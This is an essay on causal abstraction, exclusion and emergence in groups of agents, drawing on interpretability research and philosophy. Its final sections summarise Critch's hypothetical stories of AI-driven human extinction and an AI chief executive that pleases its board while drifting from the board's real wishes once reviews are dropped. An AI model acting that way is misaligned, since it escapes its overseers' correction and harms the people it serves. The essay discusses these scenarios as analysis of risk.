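Few group-level variables are likely to pass an exact test. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore allow the two sides of the equation to differ by an amount α, which depends on how the modeller measures the distance between two outcomes. In the example of the seller who copies the lower price, suppose the distance is the difference in the third price, α is the largest possible error, and the gap never exceeds 2. Then α is 1 for the model q = m and ½ for q = m − ½.

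They also prove that when the map is constructive and the two models are suitably matched, an approximate abstraction can be split into a slight change to the member-level model and an exact abstraction of the changed model. In the sellers' case, the changed model has the third seller copy the average. It is wrong about the third seller by at most 1, and the average summarises it exactly. An analyst who uses the average is therefore making a small, identifiable mistake about how one member behaves.

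Error can be measured by its average as well as by its worst case. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen et al.) extends abstraction to models that contain agents, and it averages the squared error over a fixed distribution of interventions. It treats the right measure as dependent on context. Suppose that 99 orders out of 100 set the first two prices equal, and the other sets them to 0 and 20. The model q = m is right 99 times and wrong by 10 once, so its worst error is 10 but its mean squared error is only 1. The model might be good enough for a forecaster, but not for a regulator who fears a rare price war.

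It also helps to compare the error with the size of the effect. An error of 1 hardly matters if the interventions move the third price between 10 and 40. If they move it only between 10 and 11, a model that ignores the other sellers and always predicts 10.5 will do better.

### The triviality objection

So far τ could be any map, and with that much freedom a modeller can make almost any story fit. Suppose someone explains the third seller's price by the "mood of the market", and defines the mood as cautious exactly when the first two prices lead the third seller to charge less than 10. A cautious mood will then predict a price below 10 under every intervention, whatever rule the third seller follows. No experiment could refute the claim that a cautious mood lowers prices, so we learn nothing from it about how the market works.

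Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much stronger result about neural networks. Researchers who want to know how a network does a task often propose an algorithm and ask whether it is a causal abstraction of the network. To find out, they use an alignment map, which recombines the network's internal activity into new variables, and let some of these stand for steps in the algorithm. The map must be reversible, but the definition puts no limit on how complicated it is. Sutter and colleagues show that, under five assumptions, some map will make any algorithm an abstraction of any network, at least for interventions that insert states the network reaches on other inputs. The assumptions are:

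- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Their experiments suggest that the last assumption may matter little in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, Kristi gives something away, and a language model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm first records the order in which the names appear and then picks the answer. To test an alignment, the researchers took the part of the model's internal state that represented this order in one sentence and inserted it while the model processed another. They then checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm requires. With the most flexible maps it did so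 in every case, even in untrained models with random weights. The most plausible explanation is that the map had learned the task instead of the network.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. In a different task, accuracy for one of three algorithms never rose much above 50%, even with flexible maps, apparently because the maps were still too small. The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to groups. It requires that no information be lost along the way, and some is lost when a third seller sees only the lower price. But the example of the market's mood shows that groups can have the same problem even where the theorem doesn't apply.

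Researchers have proposed several restrictions in reply. The simplest is to permit only linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. In the name task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once a model had been fully trained, and they followed its real performance more closely than flexible maps did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they can't justify the restriction in general, since there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Another approach comes from an older debate about probes, small models trained to read information out of a network. Some researchers measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others reported its accuracy alongside its complexity, but they never settled how to trade accuracy against complexity. A third option is to require the map to work on cases it was not fitted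 to. Sutter and colleagues think this should have an important role, but they leave the choice of restriction to each case.

The minimum price invites some of the same suspicion, since it too was chosen because it matched what the third seller does. But unlike the mood, it can be computed from the two prices without knowing how the third seller responded, and the rule still applies to prices nobody has tried. Averages, shares and minimums are simple maps, so a researcher who names one before looking at the outcomes has little room to fit it to them. An index of "culture" or "sentiment" leaves much more room, especially if its author adjusts the weights on dozens of survey answers until the score predicts the result. A reasonable safeguard would be to fix the weights using one set of laboratories and test the index on others.

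### What counts as setting the variable

Even when a variable was defined in advance, people can protect a causal claim about it from refutation if they may decide afterwards which actions counted as interventions on it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. Eventually he gets the result she predicted, and she takes this as proof that she was right.

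Sofia counts an action as the intended intervention only when its results agree with her model. By that standard, every model that fits the pre-intervention data will also pass every experiment. The person who defended the average price as a cause reasoned the same way, by saying that the regulator had also set the third seller's price.

The trap is harder to avoid than it looks. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions is the circular one, at least for actions that change anything in the data, if it meets four demands:

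1. If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
4. An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies between variables that the model's causal graph rules out.

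Each demand sounds reasonable, but anyone who wants a testable model has to give up at least one.

One way out is to give up the first demand and accept only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. The three researchers use this rule to refute a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease. They assume that LDL and HDL both average zero at the start, and that a heart disease score averages twice the LDL level, minus the HDL level. In untreated people, the score rises by half a unit for each unit of total cholesterol, so the model predicts the same rise when a treatment adds a unit. But a treatment that adds one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, and one that adds a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A single experiment with the first treatment refutes the model, even if the researcher has never heard of LDL or HDL. This is compatible with Spirtes and Scheines's warning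 about trials, because the ambiguity can't be detected from the trial's results alone, but comparing them with a prediction from untreated people can show that something is wrong.

Another option is to give up the second demand and count any action that gives the variable the right value, whatever else the action changes. This is strict, because a model must then also be right about interventions that have side effects. A less strict rule counts only the simplest action that gives the variable that value. The result can then depend on what "simplest" means. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person choosing among six positions, three of them on the left. Two of the left-hand positions give +1 and the one in the middle gives −1. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a left-hand position at random, going left gives +1 two times out of three. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps,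 the person always ends up in the middle and gets −1.

So a group-level variable with no definite effect in general may have one when it is changed in a particular way. Suppose again that the third seller copies the lower of the first two prices. If a regulator always moves those two prices by equal amounts, the average and the minimum change together, so raising the average by 1 raises the third price by 1. This doesn't hold if the regulator raises only the higher price, because the minimum stays the same. Anyone who makes a causal claim about a group-level variable should therefore say how it would be changed.

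Causal abstraction doesn't remove the need for this, because defining ω requires already knowing what counts as an intervention on the members. Moving to a still more detailed model raises the same question about that model, which Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald call an infinite regress. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where the detailed causal model is the network itself and a researcher can overwrite any number in it. In groups of AI agents, some variables are nearly as easy to intervene on, since an experimenter can write a price or a message directly into what an agent reads. Other variables are no easier to intervene on than they are in people. For example, a developer could try to make a language model more honest by training it on human ratings or by training it to follow written principles, and there is no agreement on whether these are the same intervention.

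An abstraction can introduce errors that the detailed model didn't have. In another of the paper's examples, a process picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, and an abstraction that satisfies Beckers and Halpern's definition rewrites the number as two binary digits. The abstraction treats the digits as separate coin tosses, so it predicts that setting the second digit to 0 leaves the first equally likely to be 0 or 1. But setting the number to 1 makes both digits 0. Under the rule that counts any action with the right value, this is a way of setting the second digit to 0, so the abstraction's prediction is wrong even though the detailed model is correct.

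A group-level model can also predict correctly where a member-level model fails, which gives people who know every member a reason to use one. Suppose the first two sellers normally charge 10 and the third charges their average. A regulator orders the first to charge 8, and a member-level model that treats this as a change to one price predicts that the third will charge 9. If the second seller hears of the order and also drops to 8, the third will charge 8 instead. Someone who used a group-level model to predict the effect of the average falling to 8 would have been right. Jørgensen and colleagues give a formal example with the same structure, in which an outcome depends on the sum of two quantities and an action may change either or both. The claim here is more modest than causal emergence, the idea that a group-level description can have more causal power than a detailed one. The third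 seller still reads two prices, and a member-level model that included both changes would also have predicted 8.

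## Whether a group can affect its own members

The third seller reads two prices, so an objector could say that the prices have all the causal influence and their average has none. A successful causal abstraction doesn't answer this, because it shows only that the simpler model predicts correctly. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this objection about minds, and his reasoning also applies to groups. If the state of a person's neurons is enough to make her arm rise, her intention to raise it seems to contribute nothing, unless the intention is identical to that state.

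### The exclusion argument

Suppose that each of 100 agents has written either R4 or #4 on a page. A newcomer reads the page and writes R4 if at least 60 of them did, and #4 otherwise. Seventy-three particular agents wrote R4, so the newcomer writes it too. The argument that the number of users did not cause this runs as follows:

1. What the agents wrote fixes how many of them wrote R4. The number could not have been different unless at least one agent had written something else.
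2. The number is still distinct from what these agents wrote, because about 2 × 10²⁴ arrangements contain exactly 73 uses of R4.
3. What the agents wrote was enough to make the newcomer write R4.
4. If one condition is enough to produce an effect, nothing distinct that the condition fixes also causes that effect.
5. So the number of users did not cause the newcomer to write R4.

The fourth premise is Kim's exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states it more broadly, as the claim that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. Philosophers usually make an exception for cases like a firing squad, where either of two bullets would have killed the victim. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if everything a group caused had two sufficient causes in that way.

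The coincidence would be extraordinary only if the causes were independent. *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies 2009) points out that we can ask whether the victim of a firing squad would have died if one member had not fired. But the number of agents who wrote R4 is not independent of the 73 agents who wrote it. If those 73 wrote R4, then at least 60 agents did, so we can't ask what the newcomer would have done if the 73 had written it but fewer than 60 agents had.

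The argument also counts against individuals as causes, which most people who use it against groups would not want. A language model's choice of word depends on the numbers inside the network, and those depend on the state of many circuits. If the agents' words exclude the number of users as a cause, the circuits exclude the agents' words in the same way. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, describes the worry that all causal power would "drain away" to the most detailed level. A methodological individualist, who wants individuals to be the causes, can't use the argument against groups without explaining why it stops at individuals.

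### Making a difference

List and Menzies reject the exclusion principle as a confusion between being enough for an effect and making a difference to it. On their account, F makes a difference to G if G is present in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, and absent in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent. Their main example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon trained to peck at red things, and only red things, that pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so the target's being red made the difference. Yablo says that causes must be proportional to their effects, meaning that they should contain as much detail as the effect depends on and no more.

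They write about minds but expect their conclusions to hold more widely. If any number of users from 0 to 100 counts as relevantly similar, their two conditions give these results for the newcomer:

| Candidate cause | Does the newcomer always write R4 when it is present? | Does the newcomer never write R4 when it is absent? |
|---|---|---|
| These 73 agents, and no others, write R4 | Yes | No, since another 73 would do |
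| Exactly 73 agents write R4 | Yes | No, since 72 would do |
| At least 60 agents write R4 | Yes | Yes |
| At least 40 agents write R4 | No, since 50 are too few | Yes |

So the cause is that at least 60 agents wrote R4, and the exact arrangement is not a cause. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion because the group-level cause excludes the member-level one, the reverse of what Kim's principle requires. It happens when the effect is realisation-insensitive, meaning it would still have occurred if a slightly different arrangement had met the same group-level condition.

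Nerve cells in a brain are a real case with the same structure. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys and used their firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of individual firings give the same overall rate. If the reach depends on that rate, then the rate made the difference, rather than the exact sequence.

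The reply fails if the exact members matter. Suppose the newcomer reads only what agent 12 wrote. Then 60 or more agents could write R4 without agent 12 being among them, and the newcomer could write #4. The number of agents writing R4 would no longer meet the first condition, and the cause would be what agent 12 wrote. List and Menzies describe a parallel case in which the pigeon pecks only at crimson. They conclude that whether a higher-level property is a cause depends on the system and cannot be settled by analysing the concept of causation.

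Individual agents can make a difference too. When 73 agents wrote R4, none of them did, because the other 72 would have been enough. When exactly 60 wrote it, each of them did, because any one could have changed the result by writing #4 instead. In the second case, the group-level cause and the individual causes coexist. The exclusion principle doesn't apply, because one agent's word alone doesn't determine whether at least 60 agents wrote R4.

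### Objections to the reply

Kim would not accept this as a refutation, because by "cause" he meant something that produces its effect, not just something the effect depends on. The newcomer's input consists of 100 messages from particular agents, so in Kim's sense those messages could be causes but the number 73 could not. List and Menzies answer that Kim never explained what production is. They add that if it just means guaranteeing an effect, it isn't causation. For example, a man who takes contraceptive pills is guaranteed not to become pregnant, but the pills are not the cause.

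That complaint is fair, but Kim's picture does mark a real difference between two ways of building the example. If software counts the entries and shows the newcomer only the line "73% use R4", the arrangement affects it only through that number. If the newcomer reads all the messages, the count exists only in how it processes them. To change the newcomer's choice, an operator could edit one line in the first setting but would have to change at least 14 messages in the second, although any 14 of the 73 would do.

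Other critics accept that causes make a difference but dispute the test. To check the second condition, List and Menzies ask what would have happened in the most similar situations where the candidate cause was absent. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, shows that the answer can depend on facts unrelated to how the effect came about. In his version of the pigeon case, scientists draw the target at random from a box holding one crimson disk and one blue disk. If the target had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. Being crimson therefore passes the test, even though the pigeon responds to red as before.

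The same thing happens if a coin toss decided whether the newcomer would read our page or one on which all 100 agents wrote #4. Without the exact arrangement of 73, nobody would have written R4, so the exact arrangement counts as a cause. Weslake makes a similar complaint in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*. Yablo's story doesn't mention how the target came to be crimson, and our judgement about the pigeon stays the same however we fill in that detail.

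Jäger also objects that List and Menzies never explain how wide a range of situations counts as most similar to the actual one. The range has to include more than the actual situation, because otherwise anything that happened would meet their first condition, but they leave its width to context. Suppose it covers only situations in which 70 to 76 agents write R4. The newcomer writes R4 in all of these, and doesn't in the nearest situations where fewer than 40 agents do. "At least 40 agents write R4" would then count as a cause, although the true threshold is 60. Anyone who applies the test to a group therefore has to state the range.

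Jäger proposes asking whether the effect required all the detail in the candidate cause. The exact arrangement guarantees that at least 60 agents write R4. If at least 60 had written it in some other arrangement, the newcomer would still have conformed, so the exact arrangement was not required, whatever the coin toss would have led to. This restores the result List and Menzies wanted in the coin case. But it also restores the exclusion principle, which here leaves only the group-level cause.

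The remedy creates a problem. Whenever at least 60 agents have written R4, the odd condition "at least 60 agents wrote R4 or the newcomer was instructed to write it" is also true. If that condition had held with fewer than 60 agents writing R4, the newcomer would have been instructed to write R4 and would have done so, so the number would not have been required either. Jäger excludes such artificial combinations, and suggests recognising them by how much less natural they are than their parts. That may be easy in this example, but it is harder for a composite such as an index of "culture".

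Weslake thinks the whole test is too strict. It requires every alternative to the cause to change the effect. The leading accounts based on intervention require only that some alternative would. He gives the example of a plant that dies if it gets no water or too much, but lives if it gets a moderate amount. Someone who forgot to water it caused its death, even though flooding it would also have killed it. By this standard the exact arrangement of 73 is a cause, because the newcomer would have written #4 if nobody had written R4. The number of users is also a cause, and neither excludes the other.

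Weslake thinks we still prefer to mention the number because doing so gives a better explanation. A listener can learn from "At least 60 agents wrote R4" which changes would have altered the outcome, but would have to guess this from "These 73 agents wrote R4", even though it is true. His view also avoids an awkward consequence of List and Menzies's view, that many events have sufficient physical conditions but no physical cause.

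Weslake seems right about causation, since few people would deny that the messages on the page helped cause what the newcomer wrote. List and Menzies, Jäger, and Weslake all allow the number of users to be a cause. They disagree only about whether the exact arrangement is a cause as well.

### Downward causation

The newcomer was not one of the 100, and it is harder to see how a group could affect its own members, which philosophers call downward causation. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) argues that wholes do not cause changes in their own parts. The paper objects to causation between a thing and its parts, but accepts that large and small things can otherwise affect each other, as when a virus infects an elephant.

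One argument against a group affecting its own members is that a cause and its effect must be distinct. The philosopher David Lewis observed that his speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause him to speak the first half of it. In the same way, agent 3's writing R4 is part of the 73 agents' writing R4, so the group can't have caused it. Another argument, from Kim, is that it would be circular for a group and its members to influence each other at the same moment. Agent 3 would have to write R4 before the group could have 73 users, and the group would need its 73 users before agent 3 could write R4.

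Neither reason applies when the group's state comes before the member's choice. Suppose the 100 agents write in rounds and each can read the previous round. In round 5, agent 12 wrote #4 while 73 others wrote R4, and in round 6 agent 12 changes to R4. The number of agents that wrote R4 in round 5 doesn't include agent 12's choice in round 6, so that number can be a cause of the choice.

Craver and Bechtel consider a delay of this kind and still have a doubt, because causation usually runs one way, while parts and wholes seem to depend on each other in the interesting cases. The height of the sun, for example, fixes the length of a shadow, and not the reverse. But once each variable is dated by round, each dependence has one direction, and nothing in round 6 affects round 5. The number in round 5 affects agent 12 in round 6, and agent 12's choice helps make up the number that others read before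 round 7.

Craver and Bechtel propose splitting every claim about downward causation into two relations. The first is constitution, which is not causal and takes no time. If the number of agents using R4 rises in round 5, that rise consists of particular agents switching to R4. The second is ordinary causation between members, as when those switches cause agent 12 to switch in round 6. Craver and Bechtel call the combination a mechanistically mediated effect, and they think it covers everything intelligible in talk of wholes acting on parts. They don't deny that organised wholes have effects that no part has alone.

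Translating a claim about a group into claims about its members is a good way to expose a bad claim. If someone blames a group's "spirit" for what a member did but can't point to anything that members did, said or left undone through which it affected that member, the claim can't be translated. But the translation can lose information. "Those 73 agents caused agent 12 to switch" omits the fact that any 60 would have been enough, assuming agent 12 has the newcomer's rule. Restoring that fact requires mentioning the number again. So the group's state affects agent 12 through the members' messages, and the number is still the shortest correct account of which messages would have had the same result.

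Someone might instead claim that a group has a property that no organisation of its members could explain. Craver and Bechtel note that such a property would be distinct from anything about the members, so its influence on them would be ordinary causation between two different things. Showing that such a property exists would be difficult, and the example of the 100 agents gives no reason to think one does.

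*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains that researchers intervene on a whole by changing its input, which then affects the parts. Suppose an operator sends a new instruction to all 100 agents, after which the group's output changes and agent 12 starts writing R4. This doesn't show that the group changed agent 12, because the instruction reached agent 12 directly. To test the group's influence, the operator would have to change what the other 99 agents write and leave agent 12's instructions alone. The count should also exclude agent 12's own earlier entry, since an agent that merely repeats itself would otherwise appear to follow the group.

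### From the group to its members and back

The sociologist James Coleman drew this route as a diagram in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), using Max Weber's thesis that Protestant doctrine encouraged capitalism as his example. To a direct arrow from a society's doctrine to its economic system, Coleman added a path that goes down to individuals and comes back up. The doctrine gives believers certain values, those values shape how they behave at work, and their behaviour together produces the economic system.

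Among the 100 agents, 73 use R4 in round 5. Agent 12 reads these uses and writes R4 in round 6, so if nobody else changes, the number of users rises to 74. The 73 uses affect what agent 12 reads, and what it reads affects what it writes. Both of those steps are causal, but the step from agent 12 writing R4 to the total of 74 is arithmetic. The direct arrow from 73 to 74 summarises this whole path. Treating it as a further influence would be double counting, like adding the team's push on the lorry to its members' pushes.

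Coleman wanted explanations to pass through individuals, but his diagram still starts from a group-level variable, and agent 12's behavior depends on that variable.

Members' effect on the group can also be far less simple than adding one to a total. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people who differ in how many others must be rioting before they join in. One person needs nobody, one needs one other, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two others replaces the person who needs one, the first person riots alone. The average number needed rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

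An observer might conclude that the second crowd was much more peaceable than the first, even though 99 of its members were the same. The average threshold therefore can't predict a riot in a crowd like this, and an explanation has to use the whole distribution of thresholds. That distribution is also a group-level variable. If everyone can see everyone else, it is enough to predict how many people riot, regardless of who has which threshold.

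### Causal emergence

So far the case for group-level causes has been that citing them lets an explanation leave out detail that makes no difference. Hoel (2016) goes further, claiming that a coarse description of a system can be more informative about its causes than a complete one. He calls this causal emergence.

He measures it by effective information. To find this, set the system to each of its possible states equally often, let it run for one step, and ask how much the result reveals about which state was set. The answer comes in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. In a formula,

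EI = H(effects) − average H(effects given the state set)

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is large if the interventions lead to many different results. The second is the noise, or how uncertain the result still is when one knows which state was set.

Suppose two agents each write R4 or #4 in every round, which gives four possible arrangements. If both write R4, they both write it again in the next round. From any of the other three arrangements, the pair moves to one of those three with equal probability. If each starting arrangement is set a quarter of the time, the four next arrangements are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next one is 2 bits. Once the starting arrangement is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits for three of the four and zero for the fourth, an average of 1.189 bits. Effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

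Now merge the three arrangements into one state, "not both R4". Each of the two remaining states leads to itself with certainty. Setting each half the time gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so the coarse description seems to have gained 0.189 bits. But the two calculations used different interventions. The fine description set "both R4" a quarter of the time, and the coarse one set it half the time. The table shows what happens when each description is tried with each set of interventions:

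| Description | How often "both R4" is set | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| Four arrangements | 1/4 | 0.811 bits |
| Two merged states | 1/4 | 0.811 bits |
| Four arrangements | 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others | 1 bit |
| Two merged states | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The measure is defined for equal frequencies, so the second and third rows apply its formula to unequal ones. The whole gain comes from changing how often each state is set. This is true in general because the coarse states can be worked out from the fine ones, so merging states can lower the information but never raise it when the interventions stay the same.

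Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, also object to the equal frequencies because they have nothing to do with how the system behaves. They further object that when Hoel sets a merged state, he sets each of the states inside it equally often and averages the results. With total cholesterol, that would be like assuming that every treatment uses LDL and HDL in equal parts. If one of the merged states leaves an animal alive and another kills it, the average is a half-dead animal, which neither state produces.

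Hoel's measure can favour merging states that have quite different effects. In one of Eberhardt and Lee's examples, a system has three states, and effective information is highest when two of them are merged. One of those two leads to a particular state 70% of the time, while the other is about equally likely to lead to either of two states. The merged state's effect is therefore ambiguous in Spirtes and Scheines's sense.

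They also show that the result can depend on how often someone observes the system. If a simplification is sound, merging states and then working out what happens over two steps should give the same answer as working out the two steps first and then merging. In another three-state example, merging first combines two of the states, but working out the two steps first leaves all three separate. On this measure, if one researcher sampled a group every hour and another sampled it every two hours, they could disagree about which group-level states it has.

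Neither criticism applies to the pair of agents. The three merged arrangements have identical effects, and two rounds give the same probabilities as one. Merging the arrangements is sensible, but it does not add causal power.

In his 2025 revision, Hoel replaces effective information with measures of how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. He still recommends equal frequencies at each level because otherwise, he argues, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. But he no longer thinks causal emergence depends on that choice, since the new measures can show a gain even when the coarse description inherits its frequencies from the fine one. He also discards mergers that misrepresent how the detailed system develops, which should remove some of the cases that troubled Eberhardt and Lee.

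One version of the new score is effective information divided by its largest possible value, which is log₂ n for n states. With equal frequencies, the pair scores 0.811/2 = 0.41 for the four arrangements and 1 for the merged states. With inherited frequencies, the merged states score 0.811/1 = 0.81, which is still higher than 0.41. But the information is 0.811 bits in both descriptions, so the score rises only because the divisor falls from 2 to 1.

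Hoel has also changed his answer to the exclusion argument. In the original theory, the level with the most effective information excluded the others. Now each level counts by the amount it adds to the score. For the pair, the four arrangements contribute 0.41, merging two of the three similar ones adds 0.17, and merging in the third adds the remaining 0.42. The 0.17 is hard to interpret, because the three arrangements behave identically and a state that combines only two of them corresponds to nothing in how the pair works.

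The other version of the score uses sufficiency and necessity directly. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes the effect probable, and necessary to the extent that the effect is improbable without it. The score is the average sufficiency plus the average necessity, minus 1. It is 0.33 for the four arrangements and 1 for the merged states, whether the frequencies are equal or inherited. Part of this gain arises because predicting whether both agents will write R4 is easier than predicting exactly which of them will. Eberhardt and Lee recommend simplifying causes and effects separately for this reason. For example, a goalkeeper facing a penalty may need only a rough description of the kick to predict whether the ball will go left or right.

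So we can keep the effect fixed and ask only whether both agents will write R4 in the next round. Both writing #4 now is fully sufficient for the answer to be no, but its necessity is only 1/3, because two of the other three arrangements lead to the same answer. The merged state "not both R4" is fully sufficient and fully necessary, so it is the better cause to name, for the same reason that "at least 60 agents" was better than "these 73". However, someone who knows the exact arrangement can predict the answer just as well.

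## Processes that shape behaviour without being agents

We can explain a newcomer's choice by the fact that at least 60 agents wrote R4, without identifying those agents. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch looks for the same kind of explanation for long chains of events. He describes processes that tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps.

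### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, which he calls robustness. The walkers also change places on the way. Those in front choose the route and those at the back follow, but it matters little who is in front at any moment, which he calls agent-agnosticism. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explains it in terms of roles. Commenting as tkgilbert, he says that to understand this sort of market failure, one should ask whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what a particular firm will do.

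A process can have one property without the other. Anyone can pass on a chain letter, but if each person sends it to only one other, the chain ends when someone throws the letter away. A company may survive the loss of any employee except its founder.

To keep one person on the walk away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade that person to leave the group. Critch suspects that some risks from AI are similar, and that changing how companies deal with one another could be easier than correcting them one at a time.

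He illustrates this with several stories in which AI leads to human extinction. In the first, companies buy software to advise their managers, and it becomes good enough to replace the managers. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials and construction, trade more and more with one another, and this "production web" eventually needs nothing from companies outside it. Its goods are so cheap that courts and regulators, who look for harm to consumers, have no case against it. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production then uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

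Humanity dies out in all four versions of the story. In the second, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the first, companies abandon them for digital currencies. The fourth, faster version starts with programs that negotiate deals by themselves, and by the second year they are covering the Earth with factories.

Critch wrote the stories to end alike, so their shared ending isn't evidence that a real economy would behave this way. He suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the market forces behind them realistic. One reviewer, who recommends the post to everyone they mentor, still thought it assumed too much efficiency, because a large company can go for years without adopting the most profitable method and customers may object to a change. The stories are more useful for stating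 Critch's claim that the outcome would have been much the same if different companies or professions had automated first. Researchers could test this kind of claim in a simulated market by changing which agents automate first and comparing the results.

Critch offers two causal attributions for the ending, and each suggests its own remedy:

| | Agent-focused | Agent-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Why humanity died out | Many agents each played a significant part, and none was mainly responsible | Competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded humans |
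| What to change | Give every agent strong preferences against marginalising or killing people | Reduce the pressure to a tolerable level, and introduce more cooperative ways of dealing |

He compares the two to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. His "flash war" story shows why both can be right. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each threatens total retaliation. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, people watch its output and have public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Either more accurate detectors or withdrawing the threats would have made the war less likely.

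"Competitive pressure" is an imprecise term. Gilbert thinks the most likely failures might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms, and breaking up a dominant firm creates more rivals. Critch, in the comments on his post, mentions antitrust law as a reason company boards fail to agree on slowing down, which suggests letting rivals cooperate more. Either policy could be defended as a remedy for harmful competition, but they change the market in different ways and could have opposite effects on how fast companies automate. Total cholesterol was an imprecise target for treatment in the same way. Critch says people still need to work out what level of pressure would be tolerable in each industry.

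### Control loops and agents

Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop behind it, meaning feedback that undoes disturbances. In the production web, the feedback is competition. If one company goes back to human managers, it loses business to companies that didn't, and the economy as a whole keeps automating. He writes that the pressure doesn't "care" (his quotation marks) whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Feedback can work without a preference, as when a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom.

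Some of these processes may be good for people. Critch endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for a market in AI regulation, which he sees as an attempt to set up a robust process that protects society.

He declines to call the processes themselves agents, because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to do so anyway, he offers an informal definition. A process running on some "host" agents is itself an agent if it meets two conditions:

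- Its boundary cuts across the boundaries of the hosts, so that it includes part of what goes on in each of them.
- It tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one host.

A traffic jam seems to meet both conditions. It involves how each driver brakes but not where they are going, and it persists when one car turns off the road. Neither condition requires a goal, so the definition would admit many things that nobody thinks of as agents. That is a good reason to follow Critch's advice and not use the definition.

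### If every company's AI served its shareholders

The stories in Critch's post loosely describe each company's objective as maximising production. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged this in the comments, asking why a company would have that objective if its AI were working for the shareholders. Such an AI would also automate, trade with the other companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would use the proceeds for what the shareholders wanted, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work to secure them. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not who benefits. Christiano concluded that the stories are dangerous only to the extent that the individual AI systems are misaligned, that is, don't do what the people they work for want.

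Christiano also argued that companies can afford to look after people. Suppose that investors on average reinvest 99% of their income, and one investor reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this investor's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31%, since 10,000 raised to the power 0.95/0.99 is about 6,900. But the loss is small only if looking after people is cheap. An investor who reinvested only 50% would be left with about 1% of the original share.

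Critch replied by describing how a company could stop serving its shareholders even with an AI that followed instructions. At first, the board meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but because they fail to bargain their way to an agreement, all the companies drift further from what people want.

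To Christiano, an AI that keeps the board happy with each decision while moving ever further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He and Critch disagreed partly about the word "aligned", because Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. They also had a factual disagreement about how much a company loses to its competitors by continuing to serve people. Christiano thinks it loses very little, while Critch thinks that failures to coordinate would make the loss large.

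Another comment pointed out that raising a company's share price is different from benefiting its shareholders, who may live in a society that the company poisons. So an AI could do exactly what a company asks and still harm its owners, as companies already do without AI. A further comment argued that governments would intervene, because a few powers control most of the world's economy and honest AI advisers would warn those powers' leaders of a disaster that would kill the leaders too. Critch was less confident, and put the chance of two or more cultures racing each other into human extinction this century at 10% or more.

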